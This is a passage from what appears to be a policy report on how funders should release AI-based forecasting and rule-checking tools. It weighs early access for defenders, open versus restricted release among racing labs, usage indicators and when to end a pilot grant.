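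Another candidate is the office of the US Director of National Intelligence, where the Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* proposes using crowd forecasting to show where agencies agree and disagree. A pilot there would need an owner from the first day. It might also need a rule that analysts must mention the crowd's forecast and explain any disagreement with it. Samotin and colleagues found that 60% of their interviewees supported such a rule, while others feared that analysts would comply only as a formality.

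**Early access for defenders** works when defenders can use the time to fix something. Suppose charter tech, the software that looks for loopholes in an institution's rules, finds a serious one within a month, and the institution needs six months to amend its rules. Releasing the software to everyone at once gives plotters six months to exploit the loophole. Giving it to the institution seven months early lets the institution close the loophole before anyone else has the software.

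The risk is that a chosen user leaks the software. If each user has a 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 18% with 10 users and 87% with 100. Early access should therefore be brief and limited to a small group. Early access is much less useful for a forecasting system, because knowing a rival's release date doesn't reveal a flaw that anyone can patch. A regulator with three months' exclusive use would gain some foresight but lose its lead when others got access.

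Someone also has to choose the defenders. OpenAI decided who could use Astra's full cyberattack abilities, and a company has reasons to prefer customers and allies to its critics. An independent body could choose under published criteria instead, though that would take longer.

### When open release helps racers

Publishing a tool for anyone to download gives everybody access on the same day, but some may be able to use it better than others. If more computing gives better answers, a laboratory that runs the tool ten thousand times will get more from it than a campaign group that runs it once on a laptop.

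How much an open release helps racers depends on what they already have. The next example also uses invented numbers, with a careful actor's use worth +10 and a racing actor's worth −4, as for the private forecasting service. Restricting a forecasting system to 20 regulators gives a 0.3 chance of changing a careful decision. Open release raises that to 0.4, because journalists and campaigners get it too.

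| | Racers have nothing as good | Racers already have an equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Only 20 regulators get it | 3 − 0.1 × 4 = +2.6 | 3 − 0 = +3.0 |
| Anyone can download it | 4 − 0.7 × 4 = +1.2 | 4 − 0.1 × 4 = +3.6 |

If the leading laboratories already have better forecasters, open release is the better choice, because it mostly helps people who had none. The remaining harm comes from smaller developers who couldn't build an equivalent, and it could be larger than the table assumes. A developer that discovers it is just behind the leaders may cut safety to catch up, and Emery-Xu and colleagues found this situation dangerous when a small lead decides the race.

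Defenders have a natural advantage with some tools. Checking whether a proposed rule would concentrate power is often easier than drafting a rule that does so unnoticed, so releasing a checker openly should help the public if proposals are visible. The advantage shrinks if plotters can work in private or people don't know which danger to check for.

### What to track, and when to stop

A funder can find out whether the order of adoption is changing only if someone records who uses the tool, and should make this a condition of the grant. Users may reasonably object to anyone reading their questions, so the developer should report categories and totals.

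| Indicator | Encouraging | Worrying |
|---|---|---|
| Time between the first AI company's use and the first regulator's | Shrinking | Growing |
| Subject of the questions | Mostly shared dangers | Mostly rivals' plans |
| Decisions that cite the tool | Several a year in each agency | Many forecasts, few citations |
| Users who compared it with an alternative in the past year | Most | Almost none |
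| Use after the subsidy ends | Continues on the agency's own budget | Collapses |

The funder should write the stopping point into the grant agreement, because the staff of a failing program will have reasons to ask for another year. Suppose the funder would consider a pilot worthwhile if at least one briefing in ten changed a decision. At that rate, the chance of 30 briefings in a row changing nothing would be about 4%, so after 30 such briefings the funder should end or redesign the pilot. This rule would have ended or changed the American intelligence market within its first year or two.

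Another reason to stop funding a tool is that regulators have started paying for a commercial product that does the same job and that outside auditors can inspect. The money will then do more in diplomacy or verification.

The funder should also recalculate the differential effect every six months, replacing the original guesses with measured use. In the earlier scoring example, the private forecasting service did more harm than good once the chance of racing use passed 0.75. If the records show that laboratories account for nearly all the use and mostly ask about each other, the funder should end the subsidy even if the product is popular. Regulators who depend on it will need notice and a copy of their records.

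Ending a grant can shut down a service the developer hosts, but not copies people have already downloaded. A funder who may later want to stop a tool's use should therefore run a restricted pilot first, and decide on open release only after seeing who used the tool and for what.
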